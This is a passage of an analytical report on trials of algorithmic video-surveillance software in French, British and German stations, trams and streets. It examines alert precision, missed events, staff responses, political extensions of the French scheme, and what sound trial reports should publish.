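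Crowding alerts depend on how operators define a crowd. They often set a high limit to avoid bothering staff, for example more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. SNCF reports that all five crowding alerts during the Olympics were correct, a precision of 100%, but with so few alerts the true precision could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movement so high that the software raised no such alerts during the Olympics, which avoided false alarms but left the detector untested.

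Hamburg's figures for its underground are harder still to interpret. In April 2026, the city government reported a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% for overcrowded and empty platforms, probably the easiest of the five kinds of event to detect. *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* points out that it gave no number of cases, so nobody can work out how uncertain the 100% is. On 8 October, Jan Krampe, a manager at the operator, told a committee of the state parliament that the 0% was partly not a percentage, and that some of the figures concerned times, such as how long the software recognised that a platform was empty. Martin Bill, a senior transport official, told the committee that there was no final report on the first phase.

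### Abandoned objects, falls, fires and guns

About 14,000 abandoned objects a year lead SNCF to cordon off an area, so it has good reason to want alerts about them. Its software raised 270 such alerts during the Olympics.

| What the software had found | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Station furniture | 94 |
| Reflections, puddles or patches of light | 35 |
| Other mistakes | 39 |
| Cleaning or maintenance equipment | 81 |
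| An object worth checking | 21 |

Cleaning equipment counts as a correct detection because someone had left it there. Only 8% of the alerts were about something SNCF wanted its staff to check.

Detecting abandoned bags is difficult because the software has to determine whether an object has an owner. It can miss an owner who is sitting down, wearing clothes the colour of the floor or standing just outside the picture. Because it doesn't identify people, it may also mistake a stranger who stops beside an abandoned suitcase for its owner and raise no alert. Bags were easiest to detect when the space around them was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

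The software also sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, especially homeless people, for abandoned objects, which the Comité d'évaluation considers a more serious error.

Alerts about falls worked so badly that the Paris police dropped them while setting up the system. Their software confused people with any object of a similar size, and the software in Cannes once mistook the pavement for a person lying down. TfL was more positive, saying its software detected several customers who had fallen and needed help, as well as people sitting with their legs over the platform edge and people sleeping rough at the entrances. But TfL gives no error rate, so its trial doesn't contradict the French one.

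Both French systems confused flames with headlights, flashing lights on emergency vehicles, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise or sunset. Cannes was the only French site to test gun detection. During the festival, the software reported people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. At the Christmas market later that year, with lower cameras and better settings, it recognised soldiers' rifles but still mistook bag straps and prams for guns. Officers were sent out on only one of its weapon alerts, which was for an unsharpened sword, a fairground prize.

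### Fights

None of these trials has published a sensitivity for real fights. The French law didn't allow the software to look for fights, although RATP and SNCF staff asked for this. TfL wanted to detect aggression but couldn't, partly because of the training data it would have needed. It detected raised arms instead, which also gave staff a way to call for help if they couldn't reach their radio. Raised arms triggered 66 alerts in a year, including tests, and the station had no reported workplace violence in that time.

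Bremen's trams provide the only published count for software aimed at attacks inside vehicles. In the first phase of the pilot, the software identified 16 possibly dangerous situations, and four of them matched incident reports. heise describes the other 12 as "false alarms or missed alerts", which leaves several possibilities:

- If the software flagged all 16 and the other 12 were harmless, its precision was 25%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere between about 10% and 50%.
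- If some of the 12 were real incidents that nobody reported, precision was higher. A driver could easily fail to notice a short scuffle at the back of the tram.
- If the 16 also include reported incidents that the software missed, both precision and sensitivity are unknown. With six false alarms and six misses, for example, both would be 40%.

The training footage is another reason for caution, because actors staged it. *Mit dieser Realsatire führte Bremen Verhaltensscanner ein* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) describes an internal note by Bremen's data protection authority, which a member of the Chaos Computer Club obtained under freedom of information law. According to the note, the tram company originally wanted software to document damage in its vehicles, but the supplier, Just Add AI, said this wouldn't be so easy and offered aggression detection instead. The actors performed assaults, thefts and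 the use of weapons on a "theatre ride" in September 2024.

The project produced nearly four hours of staged footage, according to Urban Transport Magazine. The software also analyses bystanders' reactions and is more likely to raise an alert if passengers turn round in fright. Actors turn round on cue, but real passengers may look away, film the fight or miss it because they are wearing headphones.

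Software for streets has produced even less usable evidence. The Hamburg police used the Mannheim models at Hansaplatz to test whether the models would work in another place without further training. Marx told the Berlin committee that 11 of 1,400 alerts were relevant, but these figures don't show how many attacks the software missed.

Police in Mannheim have tested the software since December 2018. Answering questions from Mayr, Bückner and colleagues in the parliamentary paper *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023), the state's interior ministry called the system's results very reliable and robust. It also said that the police used the alerts only to develop the software and didn't log them in a standard way, so nobody could compare them in detail with relevant incidents. The ministry had no experience of the software in live operation. The project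 was meant to last five years and is now in its eighth. The police couldn't name any crime that the software had solved or prevented.

### What staff did with the alerts

In the festival trial in Cannes, the software raised far more alerts than staff could use. One officer at a time monitored the system around the clock and received an average of about 119 alerts an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Almost a third went unhandled, and officers afterwards doubted that the software was useful.

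The town then raised the threshold and improved the workstation for its later events, and the officers became more positive. But nobody counted missed incidents before or after the change, so the town can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from fewer alerts.

SNCF's operators had a much lighter load, averaging 28 alerts a day across all the stations in the trial. The company needed no extra staff to handle them. One operator told the committee that the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. Opinions about abandoned-object alerts were more mixed.

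At Willesden Green, supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and could choose whether to use the system. They acknowledged over 60% of the alerts, some of them hours or days late. The share acknowledged fell towards the end of the year. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but some supervisors rarely worked at the station and had forgotten their login details, and others had never wanted to use the system. TfL did not publish monthly figures or response times that could separate these causes.

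TfL then set the software to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour without a response. This shortened the recorded average response time but also removed the slowest responses from the data.

Supervisors didn't acknowledge alerts according to how important they sounded. They acknowledged 36% of about 4,500 safeguarding alerts, which TfL had designed partly from behaviour that preceded earlier suicide attempts. They acknowledged 63% of crime and antisocial behaviour alerts, although nearly nine in ten of those were about bicycles and e-scooters. The safeguarding alerts were also mostly routine. Almost half were about people standing beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds, and another 43% were about people sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes.

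Staff can find even accurate alerts a nuisance. TfL's litter detector reliably found newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL switched it off. Night-shift supervisors knew who was working in the station while it was closed, so they asked for all alerts to be turned off during those hours, except the one for people on the track.

When the data protection authority inspected the system in Bremen, the tram company hadn't decided what a driver should do after an alert. Drivers had no screen that could show a dangerous situation. Another idea was for the control centre to check the live picture and call the driver, but the company's employees couldn't tell the inspectors what the driver should do then. The only realistic use they named was finding the right footage more easily after a complaint, Schwarzbeck reports. That wouldn't require a live alert. Later descriptions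 of the system include a signal in the driver's cab, but this still leaves open what the driver should do.

The software in Bremen helps control-room staff locate an incident by putting a coloured frame around it. The French systems named the kind of event but didn't mark it in the picture, and SNCF's operators sometimes struggled to find what had caused an alert. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred not to have one so that its operators would judge the picture for themselves. No trial compared the two displays.

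### Missed events

The trials recorded far more about false alarms than about missed incidents. SNCF compared its alerts with incidents reported to its command centre and found none that the software should have caught but missed. This check depends on staff or passengers reporting such incidents reliably. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set to detect crowding could have captured it.

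The Paris police didn't look for events the software had missed until the committee asked them to. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols entering a closed area, and a later check showed that no other patrols had been there that day. Two patrols are too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate, but the check was simple and the police could have repeated it at every site.

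The committee had wanted staff to stage abandoned bags, fires and people entering closed areas to see whether the software would react. This would have been practical for most event types. If testers staged 50 intrusions at varied times and places and the software caught 45, its sensitivity would probably be between 79% and 96%.

TfL staged many events at Willesden Green and watched recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed. It used the missed cases to improve the software but didn't publish how many there were. Its alert totals included staged events. The station had no reported weapon incidents, for example, so all six weapon alerts may have come from tests in which a police officer carried a machete and a handgun.

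### The case for continuing

Police and transport companies argue that these trials were too short, and their conditions too unusual, to show what the software can do. During the Olympics, so many officers, guards and volunteers were on the streets and in stations that they would have noticed most incidents anyway. SNCF avoided the stations with the most security staff for this reason. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the software's practical value was limited but real, and that the low number of interventions wasn't enough to judge it by.

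The software did help in some places with few staff. It alerted SNCF's operators to a person in a closed tunnel and to another on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord. At Vaires-sur-Marne, it monitored a large uninhabited island where the police had no permanent patrols. The committee also mentions that RATP halved its intervention time after an alert, but doesn't give the times.

Many users want to keep the software. Five of six SNCF operators in an internal survey favoured further trials, and the head of the Paris police told parliament that he strongly supported an extension. One police operator told the committee that the technology was perhaps the future but not the present. Operators are well placed to judge whether a screen is easy to use, but not how many incidents the software missed.

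In Germany, Hamburger Hochbahn calls its first tests promising and plans to add two more stations. Mannheim's city government argues that software doesn't tire as people do, and that the cameras would intrude less on passers-by if staff looked only at scenes the software had selected. The second benefit requires staff to stop watching the other pictures, which the police can't safely allow until they know how much the software misses.

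In Mannheim, 58% of survey respondents in 2022 and 2023 said the cameras made them feel safer, up from 51% in 2020, according to Mayr and colleagues. But they were responding to the cameras as a whole, at a time when police officers still did all the detecting.

After its trial, TfL turned to detecting people and objects on the tracks, which software recognises more reliably than other events. Time Out's *TfL could start using AI to keep Londoners safe on tube platforms* (2025) reports that TfL was giving this priority, with technology already being tested at Custom House station in east London.

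France has continued with the software without settling whether it works. Its first scheme ended on 31 March 2025. The French Senate found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the scheme permanent or dropping it. An attempt to extend it through a transport security bill failed in April 2025, when the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes.

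A law of 20 March 2026 then revived the scheme until 31 December 2027, according to the Assemblée nationale. Deputies later debated an amendment that would extend it to the end of 2030. The amendment would also allow the software to be used at buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, not only at large events. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures of RIPOST, a new security law. The Constitutional Council upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

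The operators' strongest argument is that the Olympics were an unusual time. That is a good reason to run another trial, but it isn't evidence that the software would do better on an ordinary night. A longer trial with the same gaps in its records wouldn't provide that evidence either.

### What a sound trial must publish

A trial report should state how long the software ran on each camera and how long staff monitored its alerts. Without these durations, the 16 situations in Bremen could mean one a day or one a month. The report should also give the date of every change to the software, cameras or thresholds, and count staged events separately from real ones.

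Testers of a graded system should report the number of alerts per operator-hour at each level. They should also report this number for the busiest hour, which shows whether the company has enough staff.

Precision also needs a separate figure for each level, and RATP's way of counting is a good model. Testers can record whether the software recognised the event correctly, whether it was relevant and whether anyone acted on it. For an invented red level, the result might be:

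| Red alerts in the trial | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 100% |
| Event recognised correctly | 320 | 80% |
| Relevant | 120 | 30% |
| Somebody intervened | 60 | 15% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this level as 80% accurate, even though a guard sent to every red alert would find a relevant event less than a third of the time. TfL's supervisors could mark each alert as invalid, valid with no action required or valid with action required. TfL therefore had much of the information for such a table, but its report doesn't give the totals.

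Testers also need to count misses by level, including dangerous events that the software rated yellow instead of red. They can find dangerous events that stayed green by using emergency calls, incident reports and staged events, and by watching a random sample of footage without knowing how the software scored it. But calls and reports leave out events nobody noticed, staged events may be easier to recognise than real ones, and a random sample will contain few dangerous events.

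Testers should measure response times from the start of the event, which they can usually find on the recording. If the software takes 40 seconds to detect a fight and an operator opens the alert five seconds later, timing from the alert gives a response time of five seconds instead of 45. Testers should publish the time until somebody opened the alert, the time until help arrived and the number of alerts that nobody answered. They should also give the time within which nine out of ten responses took place, because a single average would obscure the slowest cases.

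None of the trials measured harm from false alarms. To do so, testers would have to record how many people guards or police approached because of a false alert, whether they searched those people, checked their papers or moved them on, and how long each encounter took. They should also interview some of the people approached, since someone may feel humiliated by what an officer records as a two-minute conversation. Separate figures for people sleeping rough and people with disabilities would show whether the harm keeps falling on the same groups. Where the software can trigger loudspeaker messages, testers should also count those played because of false alerts.

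The most important figure is the difference the software makes. Before-and-after comparisons measure this poorly because crime, weather, staffing and events also change. A better design runs the software all the time but shows staff its alerts only in randomly chosen weeks. In the other weeks, staff work as before, and the testers later check what the software would have reported.

Mannheim would be a good place for this. In the first ten months of 2023, its operators found 552 relevant incidents without help from the software, or 1.8 a day, and the police intervened immediately in 61% of them. At that rate, a six-month trial would include about 330 incidents, half of them in weeks with alerts. The testers would then have a more than 80% chance of detecting a rise in immediate interventions from 60% to 75%. They would have to identify incidents the same way in weeks with and without alerts,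 for example from emergency calls and recordings, because the software might otherwise add minor incidents that nobody would have noted before. If operators opened alerts sooner in the weeks with the software but help arrived no earlier, the police would do better to spend the money on patrols than on more accurate detection.
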